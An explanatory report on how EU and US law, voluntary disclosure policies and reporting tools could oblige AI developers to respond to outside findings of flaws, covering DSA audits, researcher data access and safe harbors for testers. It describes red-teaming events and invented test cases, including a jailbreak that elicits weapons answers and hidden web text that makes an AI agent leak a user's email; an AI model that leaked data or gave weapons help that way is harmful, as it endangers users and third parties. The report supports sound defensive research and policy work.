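# Laws that could make AI developers respond to outside findings

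## What counts as a duty to respond to an outside finding

An outside finding is evidence of a fault or risk in an AI system that comes from someone who does not work for the developer, the company that built the system. EU law usually calls the developer the "provider". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer using a hiring tool. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many outside findings about models already on the market, including safeguards that fail when the user writes in a language with little training data.

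Whether a developer has to respond to an outside finding depends on which law applies. In the European Union, the relevant rules are in the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. In the United States, they are mostly in state and city law, supplemented by general liability and consumer protection law.

### Where findings come from, and what one developer did with them

Academics publish studies of released models, and journalists test products and report the results. Security researchers look for ways to break into a system or turn it against its user. Auditors test for a fee, often paid by the developer or a deployer. At public red-teaming events, volunteers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three such events. It reports that organisers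 usually gather people, give them access to the system, ask them to provoke bad behaviour and analyse the results.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort testers by their distance from the developer. The developer's own staff are first-party testers, contractors are second-party, and people with no contract are third-party. The contract matters because it tends to include a confidentiality agreement. Contracted testers told Singh and colleagues that they often avoided telling the company that hired them about a safety problem, so that they could still write about it later.

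An exercise in August 2024 shows how a willing developer handles outside findings. At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people spent two days attacking OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and filed 200 reports. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise from the developer's perspective, since most of them worked for Ai2 or for UL Research Institutes, its partner on the judging panel. A report succeeded only if it showed that OLMo departed from its model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and performance.

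The panel sent most reports back at the first review, typically because the participant had shown one instance of a known weakness and the panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure. After complaints, it began paying $50 for an interesting single example and kept the $500 prize for a demonstrated pattern. By the end of the first day, it had to withdraw the $50 prize for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) because people could mass-produce them. One security engineer, annoyed by both decisions, learned to demonstrate patterns and won $2,350 of the $7,400 that the organisers paid out.

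The clearest response concerned legal advice. A participant noticed that a reader could take the model card to endorse using OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model's advice contained errors and invented material. Ai2 changed the card to rule the use out. But the panel's remit was the documentation, and McGregor and colleagues could only say that later versions of the model and its safety filter would benefit from the reports. This was a real response, but it required little of Ai2. If a flaw is by definition a gap between what a model does and what its developer promises in the documentation, the developer can fix it by changing either the model or the documentation. When only the documentation changes, a user who never opens the model card gets the same bad advice as before.

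### Four duties and three questions

A developer that receives a finding can acknowledge it, assess it, report it to an authority, explain its decision or correct the fault. Acknowledging a finding doesn't commit the developer to doing anything else, so the other four responses are the ones to look for in a statute. Each still leaves the developer some discretion.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What it may still do |
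|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess | Examine a risk or a reported fault | Conclude that the fault is tolerable |
| Duty to report | Tell an authority about an event or fault | Leave the fault in place |
| Duty to explain | Adopt a recommendation or give reasons for not doing so | Refuse, with reasons |
| Duty to correct | Fix the fault, reduce the risk or withdraw the product | Choose the mildest remedy the law accepts |

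A developer can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. It can report a fault it never fixes, or fix one without telling anyone. At DEF CON, Ai2 voluntarily assessed the reports, gave reasons for its rejections and made what could loosely be called a correction.

How effective a duty is also depends on what triggers it, whom it binds and who can enforce it. The trigger might be a death, an auditor's report or the developer's knowledge of a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that makes a breach of safety or security policy possible, whether or not it has harmed anyone. A test result is ordinarily a flaw and not yet an incident, so a law that applies only to incidents will not usually cover it.

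The duty could bind the company that trained a model, the company that built a product on it or the organisation that uses the product, and these may be three different parties. A law that binds only employers places no duty on the vendor of a biased hiring tool, even if only the vendor can repair it. A regulator, a public prosecutor or an injured person who sues may have the power to enforce the duty, but if nobody does, it is closer to advice.

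Who can enforce a duty to respond depends partly on whom the developer owes it to. Suppose a law requires developers to report dangerous faults to an agency. A researcher who has emailed the developer about such a fault cannot use that law to demand a reply, and may never learn whether the developer filed the report. If nothing happens, the researcher can write to the agency and hope it acts. If the developer owed the duty to the finder instead, the researcher could demand an answer, perhaps with reasons, and complain to someone if none came. A duty to the regulator may still do more for public safety, since a regulator can have powers that no researcher has, such as fining a company or inspecting its records. How well that duty works, however, depends on how much attention the regulator gives it.

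### Four invented test findings

The following findings are invented and concern no real product. They put the same facts to every law.

| Label | Invented finding |
|---|---|
| VOTING | A chatbot gives false voting instructions in 30 of 100 trials in Spanish and 5 of 100 in English. |
| HIRING | A CV-ranking tool selects 30 of 100 CVs from one ethnic group and 50 of 100 matched CVs from another. |
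| WEAPONS | A reusable prompt gets a model to answer weapons questions that it should refuse. |
| EMAIL | Hidden text on a web page makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, leak the user's email. |

VOTING and HIRING are findings about rates. A single answer or rejected CV proves little, and Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of this kind state how often the bad output appears. If the hiring tool treated the two groups alike, a difference as large as the one found would occur by chance about four times in a thousand, on a standard test for two proportions. For the chatbot, the figure is a few times in a million. WEAPONS and EMAIL are findings about a safeguard that can be made to fail at will, so it matters most that the developer can reproduce them.

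Real testing has involved cases much like EMAIL. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition to hijack 13 leading models. NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI centre analysed the results with the UK AI Security Institute and several of the models' developers.

All four cases are deliberately ones in which no one has yet been harmed, so a law that covers these findings applies to warnings. Other laws may still apply once harm has occurred, even if they don't cover the findings themselves.

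### What developers do when no law compels them

In July 2023 the leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report faults. Almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, published an assessment that few had kept the promise.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, which set out what outsiders may test and where they should send the results. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel, 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16% had an unpaid reporting programme. The rest offered little more than an address. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Of the policies that did, 65% gave a timetable for replying, which is about the closest voluntary practice comes to a duty to the finder.

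These policies would cover some of the four invented findings more often than others. EMAIL is a case of prompt injection, in which planted text takes over a model's instructions. Piao and colleagues counted ten policies that accepted such reports and four that excluded them. WEAPONS is a jailbreak, which three policies accepted and eight excluded. VOTING comes closest to what the industry calls hallucination, false output that the system presents as fact; one policy accepted it and six did not. The count has no separate category for discrimination, the subject of HIRING. The numbers are small and cover only what companies had written by August 2025, not how they treated the reports they received. Still, the policies clearly favour conventional security. The law has also gone furthest on security, with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act prescribing how manufacturers handle such flaws.

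To justify the exclusions, Google's policy said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete mitigation may be infeasible, while Meta pointed to results that testers cannot consistently reproduce. These reasons have some merit, since a model's tendencies cannot be patched like a line of faulty code. But the point about the user's own session is a poor answer to WEAPONS, where the user is the danger and the possible victims are elsewhere. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) also dispute the claim that repair must be slow, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

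Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both test models from outside, found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the route was a bounty programme. Researchers had to be accepted into it and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company graded their findings against criteria they could not see. Anthropic had a more open channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which required no confidentiality agreement and left researchers free to warn other affected companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

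In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a finding much like WEAPONS to the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. This is only his account of one email, and the company may have acted on the finding without telling him. He has no way to find out, but a duty to explain would require the company to tell him. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability plays a part, since a record of the warning could later help someone who sues.

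### The finder's own legal risk

A researcher may also hesitate to report a finding because the testing broke the developer's terms of service. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work that safety testing requires, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced existing works.

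Two American statutes add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical locks on copyrighted works. There is less evidence for this legal risk. The penalties that the 2024 paper reports against AI testers are suspended accounts, most of them anonymous, and its examples of legal action come largely from older kinds of security research. But a threat can deter researchers even if nobody carries it out, particularly when their other work depends on the same account.

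As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises, which they called safe harbors. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The technical one is a promise not to penalise those people's accounts, and to reinstate any suspended by mistake. Several companies already had a safe harbor, but mostly for conventional security work. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, which removes much of the protection.

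Protection has since grown, but unevenly. The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. She seems to have had in mind work such as tests for discrimination like HIRING. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor in January for its customers to adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support the researcher if someone else sues. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and it does not bind prosecutors.

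### Proposals for a common reporting system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, a group of 34 specialists in computing, security, law and policy, named three obstacles to reporting flaws in AI: the field had no culture of reporting them, little infrastructure for receiving reports and no legal protection for outside testers. Longpre and Appel wrote in their summary of the paper that, as a result, many researchers report nothing, and others report a flaw to only one developer when several share it. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre wrote that findings either disappear into a developer's inbox or lead to a public shaming on social media, and that neither route ensures that the flaw is fixed.

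The group proposed a standard flaw report that gives the system's details, the steps to reproduce the problem and the policy it violates. Developers would run reporting programmes that cover safety as well as security, and would protect testers who follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. Nadine Farid Johnson, a co-author at the Knight First Amendment Institute, added that the paper urges governments to explore disclosure frameworks and to favour externally tested systems when they buy. These measures would help findings reach developers, but developers would still decide whether to act on them, though publicity might put pressure on them.

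FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that several of the same researchers released on 1 July 2026, implements part of this plan in software. Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also saw little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. In FLARE-AI, the finder enters six pieces of information and answers further questions when the case requires them. The tool then produces one machine-readable report that the finder can send to several developers, public bodies and incident databases at once.

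According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists at the university's CERT Coordination Center review incoming reports and arrange disclosure with the affected companies when a report warrants the effort.

 

CERT has coordinated repairs to ordinary software since 1988, so this link sends AI findings to experienced people. But *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the launch version of the network as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and the designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Developers take part by choice, and FLARE-AI does not prepare filings for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Finders can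 download their reports, however, and a finder who keeps a copy and proof of sending it has some evidence of what the developer knew and when. Under a law that applies once a developer knows of a flaw, that evidence could matter more than FLARE-AI's delivery of the report.

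## Annual audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online services that host other people's content or help users find it, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply only to the largest of these services. Every year, the company behind such a service must hire an outside auditor to check whether it complies with the Act. If the auditor recommends a change, the company must either make it or explain in writing why it refuses. The auditor's conclusions count as outside findings, even though the company orders and pays for the audit.

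### Which services the strictest rules cover

The strictest rules apply to services that the European Commission designates as "very large online platforms" or "very large online search engines". The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. On 6 November 2026, the Commission's list of designated services had 28 entries, including YouTube, TikTok, Wikipedia and Amazon's store. The Commission can also end a designation, as it did in May 2025 for Stripchat, an adult site with fewer than 45 million users.

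ChatGPT is the only chatbot with its own entry on the list. The Commission designated it as a search engine on 31 August 2026, and it is listed with 159.1 million monthly users. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, so ChatGPT has not yet had to be audited.

Other AI products come under the rules if they form part of a designated service. Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, is not designated separately, but in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and the recommender systems of X, the social network that offers it. The rules should likewise cover AI features in Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, which are both designated search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules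 for auditors, expressly refers to chat functions that a platform builds on large language models.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million are users of its search function, while many conversations never involve a web search. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. However, they think the chat function could be one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The designation's scope matters for a finding like VOTING. If the chatbot took a wrong registration deadline from a web page, the error falls within the search function, but if it produced the deadline from its training alone, OpenAI could argue that the designation does not cover the error.

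### The duties to assess and reduce risks

Article 34 requires a company to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of its service, according to the summary in Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). The risks listed in the Act include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's well-being. For most of these, the company must consider foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A test result can therefore be relevant evidence even if the fault it reveals has not yet harmed anyone.

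The company must also examine what drives each risk, such as its algorithms, its content moderation, its advertising systems and attempts to manipulate the service. It must take regional and linguistic differences into account, so the assessment can cover a chatbot that is reliable in English but unreliable in Spanish.

Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified. This comes close to a duty to correct, but the company chooses the measures and must weigh their effect on fundamental rights. A search engine that gives bad answers about elections might retrain its model, show a link to the electoral authority or stop answering such questions.

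A large platform must assess its risks by the date the rules start to apply to it, at least once a year after that, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. An email from a researcher does not trigger a risk assessment or an audit.

### How the audit works

Article 37 (full text in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*) requires a large platform to be audited at least once a year at its own expense. The company chooses the auditor, but it may not hire a firm that has sold it other services on related matters in the previous 12 months, or one that has already audited it under the Act for ten years in a row. The fee may not depend on the result. These rules reduce the auditor's conflict of interest but do not remove it, because the company can still hire a different auditor the following year.

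The European Commission's Delegated Regulation sets out the procedure:

1. Before the audit work begins, the company describes its internal controls, the procedures by which it monitors its own compliance. It also hands over the benchmarks against which it measures itself, and gives the auditor access to data, staff, premises and test systems.
2. The auditor bases its criteria on those benchmarks. It also sets a materiality threshold, the size of error that would affect its conclusion.
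3. The auditor tests the internal controls and analyses whether the company complies with each obligation. It must test the underlying systems, including algorithms, if it has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary.
4. For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
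5. Where a conclusion is not simply positive, the auditor can recommend specific measures and a time in which to take them. Article 37 requires recommendations if the overall opinion is anything less than positive.

For risk assessments, the auditor must also examine how the company judged the probability and severity of each risk, what information it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. To assess mitigation, the auditor compares the risk before and after the company acted. The Delegated Regulation suggests examining algorithms through simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing. An auditor could therefore do much of what volunteers do at a red-teaming event, with far better access.

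EY, the accounting firm that audits Google, set a materiality threshold under which it treated an obligation as unmet if a control worked for less than 95% of the period or the error rate exceeded 5%, among other grounds. At Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping, two of 30 sampled replies (6.7%) to people who had reported illegal content did not explain how to challenge the decision, so EY's conclusion was negative.

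### One month to adopt the advice or explain

Under Article 37(6), a company whose audit report is not "positive" must "take due account" of the auditor's recommendations with a view to carrying them out. This applies even if the auditor only added comments. Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the company must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out its measures. If it does not follow a recommendation, it must justify this in the report and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance the auditor identified.

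The one-month deadline applies only to the audit implementation report. Repairs can take longer, and EY typically gave Google six months. The phrase "any alternative measures" seems to allow a company to take none. Article 37(6) does not define an adequate justification or require the company to get it approved. A company could refuse every recommendation and still comply with the paragraph, provided that it gave reasons.

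A company that rejects an auditor's advice must still comply with the rest of the Act. If the auditor found its mitigation measures inadequate, Article 35 still binds the company and the Commission can still bring a case. Reporting rules also make it harder to ignore the advice silently. The company must send the audit and implementation reports to the Commission and the national regulator, and must publish them, with confidential material removed, within three months of receiving the audit report. The following year's auditor then has to check whether the company met its Article 37 obligations.

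### How Google and X responded

Google's 2025 report responds to EY's second annual audit of Google's five designated services. X's *Audit Implementation Report* responds to an audit that FTI Consulting, a business consultancy, completed in August 2024. X then switched to the accounting firm BDO, which carried out the next audit and described it in *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*. X (2025) responded to that audit in September.

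| Audit | Negative conclusions | Result on risk assessment and mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 (EY) | 21 of 352 obligations, counted across five services | Positive with comments for every service |
| X, 2024 (FTI) | At least 7 | Negative on the analysis of risk factors and on mitigation |
| BDO on X, 2025 | None among the obligations it assessed | No conclusion |

Google accepted most of the advice. For example, EY found that Google Shopping's policy on product ratings lacked a concise summary of its main points. Google agreed to add one and was working to meet EY's deadline of 28 February 2026. It had already dealt with 18 of the 21 negative findings when it wrote its report. Nine of those dated from the first audit, and Google fixed them during the second. This is reasonable evidence that the recommendations led to fixes, although some took more than one audit cycle.

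Google objected to the rule that one failure makes the whole audit opinion negative, since its services had complied with 94% of the obligations. The objection is reasonable, because a service gets the same overall label for a missing policy summary as for a worthless risk assessment. Anyone who wants to know how a platform performed has to read the conclusions on individual obligations.

Google did not refuse any recommendation outright, but it avoided committing to one about YouTube. EY noted that desktop users without a YouTube channel could not use the built-in mechanism for reporting illegal content and had to find a web form in the Help Center. It said YouTube "should consider" opening the mechanism to everyone. Google replied that YouTube was considering the recommendation and would determine how far a change was "necessary and appropriate". Google neither offered a plan nor gave reasons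 for refusing, but YouTube could claim to be following the recommendation because EY had only advised it to consider the change. How much Article 37(6) requires of a company therefore depends on how firmly the auditor words its recommendations.

X's response in 2024 was more combative, though it accepted FTI's negative findings on the contents of its transparency reports. FTI found, for instance, that X did not report how many users it had suspended for sending manifestly unfounded notices or complaints. X promised to separate these suspensions from those for illegal content in reports from the last quarter of 2024. This was a small concession, since X had published similar information the year before.

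X refused the advice that would have required larger changes. FTI had seen no evidence that X's risk assessments were "robust and effective", and complained that they did not explicitly address the effects of different languages. It recommended a full assessment of each recommender system, the software that selects posts for users. FTI also found that X judged its controls only by how much prohibited content users reported after its systems had missed it, so X could not confirm that the controls were reducing risks as intended. FTI recommended clear objectives, performance indicators and tests for each control.

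X rejected both sets of recommendations for the same reason. It said the Commission was already investigating its compliance with these articles and the auditor's findings might conflict with the eventual decision, so X would wait. Under alternative measures, it wrote "Not applicable".

The worry about conflicting instructions has some merit, but it is a weak reason for doing nothing. X did not explain how a Commission decision could make it wrong to measure whether its safeguards work. The wait could also be long, since the Commission opened its proceedings in December 2023 and imposed its first fine on X two years later. Still, X gave a reason, and Article 37(6) contains no test for rejecting it.

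FTI also recommended stronger age checks, because X accepted whatever age a user entered unless it had evidence that the age was false. X refused this recommendation too, but explained its refusal more fully. It said that minors made up a very small share of its users and that the Commission was still preparing guidelines. It also argued that the technical standard FTI had suggested could require more personal data than the Act allows platforms to demand. A duty to explain is most useful when it produces reasons like these, which readers can check and dispute.

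The 2025 audit gave X even less to respond to. BDO considered 75 requirements but declined to reach a conclusion on ten that the Commission was investigating, including the main duties to assess and mitigate risks. BDO argued that the proceedings pointed to possible breaches and that it lacked the documents to understand the Commission's reasons. It issued a qualified negative opinion overall but would otherwise have chosen "positive with comments". Another 14 requirements were not triggered during the audit period, so BDO assessed only the design of X's procedures for them.

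X reported that BDO had made no recommendations, so X had nothing to adopt or refuse. BDO's reason for having no findings about risk was the Commission's investigation, which X had used a year earlier, in 2024, as an excuse for not acting on its auditor's findings about risk. BDO could have been less cautious, since FTI had examined the same duties while the investigation was already open. Google did not face this problem because, by November 2026, the Commission had sent its services requests for information but had not opened proceedings against any of them under the Act.

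### Company benchmarks and limited testing

Critics said that the auditors in the first round relied on benchmarks set by the platforms and did little to test the risk assessments. The documents support much of this criticism.

The audits rely on benchmarks by design. The Act uses open terms such as "without undue delay" and "effective", and the European Commission left companies to make the first attempt at turning them into standards that an auditor can apply. If a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks it needs improvement, the Delegated Regulation calls for a conclusion of "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. BDO described X as responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks, and warned that different acceptable benchmarks could produce materially different results. A company that sets itself an easy benchmark therefore has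 a good chance of a favourable conclusion.

The Delegated Regulation does, however, require the auditor to judge whether the company assessed risks appropriately and mitigated them effectively. FTI's criticism of X shows that an auditor can use this authority, even if the company then ignores the advice.

EY's recommendations to Google on Articles 34 and 35 were much milder. EY made the same seven for all five services. They covered recording the reasons for risk scores, improving templates, clarifying the wording of risk statements and tracking the progress of mitigation measures. EY did not use them to ask any service to reduce a particular risk. It may have found the underlying work sound, as its conclusions imply. But it also asked Google to record enough information for an auditor to repeat the risk ratings, which suggests that repeating them had been difficult.

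Google reported that it had added this information to its 2025 assessments. If so, later auditors can check the ratings more thoroughly than in the first round. Scrutiny of risk at X declined, from a critical assessment in 2024 to none in 2025. The evidence from these two companies doesn't support a general claim that the audits are getting better.

### What happens to a stranger's report

The duty in Article 37(6) applies only to recommendations from the auditor the company has hired. If a university team ran the same test and sent the company the same advice, this article would not require the company to respond.

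An outsider's work can still enter the process indirectly. The auditor has to ask what sources a company used in its risk assessment and whether it relied on scientific insights. The auditor may also consider published research by vetted researchers, who have official approval to obtain platform data, but has no obligation to look for it. The template for audit reports has a section for any third parties the auditor consulted, with the date and what they contributed. A researcher could therefore write to the auditor as well as to the company. If the auditor agrees with the researcher's finding, it can turn the finding into a recommendation, and the company then has to respond.

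Suppose that the chatbot in VOTING belongs to a designated search engine and gave the false instructions while searching the web. A researcher tells the company that the chatbot makes more errors in Spanish than in English. At the error rates in VOTING, 10,000 questions about voting in each language would produce about 3,000 false answers in Spanish and 500 in English. The company need not reply to the researcher, but its risk assessment has to cover both elections and linguistic differences. After receiving the report, the company would struggle to describe the problem as unforeseeable.

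The company could still conclude that the risk is small, perhaps because few people ask the chatbot how to vote or because a link to the electoral authority appears beside each answer. If it identifies a systemic risk, Article 35 requires it to take effective measures, but not necessarily the one the researcher proposed. The auditor might then recommend that the company test voting answers in every language it offers, and the company would have to do so or explain why it had not. If the auditor only recommended better documentation of language risks, the company could follow the advice in full while the chatbot kept giving the same false answers.

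The process is also slow. For a service that the Commission designated on 31 August 2026, the first audit period begins around the start of January 2027, and the auditor has up to a year to finish. The implementation report is due a month later, and the company has up to three months after receiving the audit to publish. A researcher who reported the voting fault in January 2027 might not see a public response until spring 2028, after any election held in 2027. The company must mitigate the risk throughout that time, but the researcher cannot use the audit to make it act sooner.

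Articles 34, 35 and 37 do not apply to a service the Commission has not designated, even if its chatbot gives the same false answers. They also do not bind a developer merely because it supplies a model to a designated platform, since the duties fall on the company that provides the platform. ChatGPT was outside the strictest rules until its designation, so a researcher with a finding like VOTING could not have relied on any of these three articles before then. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as an online search engine since 2024, but only for the Act's general obligations.

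## Researchers' access to platform data and the Commission's cases against X

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from large platforms, which they can use to study systemic risks in the EU and to check whether a platform's safeguards work. Neither Article 40 nor the audit rules in Articles 34, 35 and 37 require the platform to respond to what researchers find. But the European Commission can use their evidence in a case against the company, which can end in an order or a fine.

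### Public and non-public data

Article 40 has separate rules for data that a platform displays to its users and data that only the company holds. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. They might ask, for example, to use a searchable library of public posts.

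The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* lists the conditions for researchers' access to platform data. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and show that they need it. They may use the data only for research on systemic risks in the EU. People at non-profit organisations qualify as well as those at universities. The platform must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

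According to Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), this rule allows researchers to collect or scrape whatever the platform shows in its public interface. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, reported inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. Having the platform itself judge the applications may make these problems worse, because it has little reason to welcome research into its own failings.

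Researchers who want non-public data must be approved as "vetted researchers" by a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the Act in each EU country. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. Much of this work falls to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, because most of the very large platforms are based in Ireland. Vetted researchers may request data such as personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute.

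### How a researcher becomes vetted

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for non-public data, which took effect on 29 October 2025. Together with Article 40 itself, it creates the following steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in the platform's home country or to the one in the researcher's own. The application must prove affiliation with a research organisation, declare independence from relevant commercial interests and disclose funding. It must also explain why the project needs the data and how the team will protect it.
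2. The home-country coordinator has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researcher why it will not. It can take longer in justified cases if it explains the delay and names a new date.
3. The reasoned request states when access begins and ends and what form it takes. The platform might transmit the data, or the researcher might have to analyse it inside a secure computing environment.
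4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would create a significant risk to security or confidential information. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. Commercial interests may justify stricter security but not an automatic refusal.
5. If the platform still objects, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline. If it agrees, mediation must begin within 20 working days and last no more than 40. If the mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

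A dispute that used all of these periods would last nearly eight months, even if the coordinator never needed extra time. The platform may also go to court at any point. This timetable suits a study of how a recommender system affects teenagers over several years, but it is of little use for investigating a fault that appears three weeks before an election.

The platform must publish a catalogue of the data it holds and keep the catalogue updated to reflect its risk assessments and audits. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data it leaves out. This matters because a company that has overlooked a risk will probably not list the data that would reveal it.

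Coordinators must publish an overview of every request they send to a platform. The Delegated Regulation does not require them to publish the applications they reject, so nobody can work out a success rate from these overviews alone.

### Researchers must publish, but platforms need not reply

A vetted researcher must commit to making the results public free of charge. The Delegated Regulation requires the platform to supply the data, explain how to read it and tell the coordinator within three working days that access has begun, but it does not require the platform to read the finished study, reply to it or fix any fault it describes. Researchers who use the public-data route do not have to publish their results to get access.

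In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Delegated Regulation, the Commission describes researchers' findings as potentially "valuable input" for enforcing the Act. Critical studies are therefore meant partly for the regulator. A platform that ignores a study does not breach Article 40, but if the study has revealed a systemic risk, the platform may be breaching its separate duty to assess and reduce such risks.

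A platform must at least answer the recommendations of the auditor it hires. After months of work on the platform's data, a vetted researcher might have better evidence about a particular risk and still receive no response.

### Whether the access covers a chatbot's behaviour

Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but not a right to test a model, receive free queries or attack its safeguards. The Delegated Regulation's examples of data that researchers might request include users' exposure to content, recommendations, advertising, content moderation and the results of experiments on new features. The examples do not include a chatbot's answers, but the list is open-ended, and a researcher could argue that a record of those answers is data about a systemic risk.

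Suppose that VOTING concerns a chatbot in a designated search engine. The researchers found the false instructions by typing in questions, which they can do without Article 40. But they cannot tell from this how many people asked such questions and received false answers. They could apply for anonymised records of election questions and the chatbot's replies, or for the results of the company's pre-launch tests. The company might object that the conversations contain private information, and the coordinator would then have to decide whether a secure environment was enough protection.

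Access to public data helps researchers when a chatbot posts its answers publicly. Grok does this on X, where users can tag its account in a post and receive a public reply. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so researchers have far less to collect.

Article 40 is less useful for WEAPONS and EMAIL because both findings require someone to attack a system, and the article does not suspend terms of service that prohibit such attacks. A vetted researcher could at most ask for the company's records of similar failures. HIRING falls outside the article unless the CV-ranking tool is part of a designated service.

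### How the Commission can compel a platform to act

Researchers can send their findings to the Commission, and a user can complain to the national coordinator. Neither of them can require the Commission to open a case. If it does take up the evidence, it has these powers under the Act:

| Power | What it means for the company |
|---|---|
| Request for information | The company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one made by formal decision. False or misleading answers can lead to a fine of up to 1% of annual worldwide turnover. |
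| Formal proceedings | The Commission takes over the matter from national regulators and gathers evidence. The Act sets no deadline for finishing. |
| Interim measures | In an urgent case, the Commission can order temporary changes if there is a risk of serious damage to users and the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. |
| Binding commitments | The company offers changes. The Commission can make them binding and close the proceedings. |
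| Non-compliance decision | The Commission finds a breach and orders the company to end it within a reasonable period. |
| Fines | A breach can cost up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. |

The Commission does not have to use these powers in order, and the threat of one can be enough. In April 2024, it opened proceedings over a programme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to order a suspension. TikTok suspended the programme in the EU two days later. In August, the Commission made TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw the programme binding. This is the fastest the Act has worked, but the case concerned a single feature that the company could switch off.

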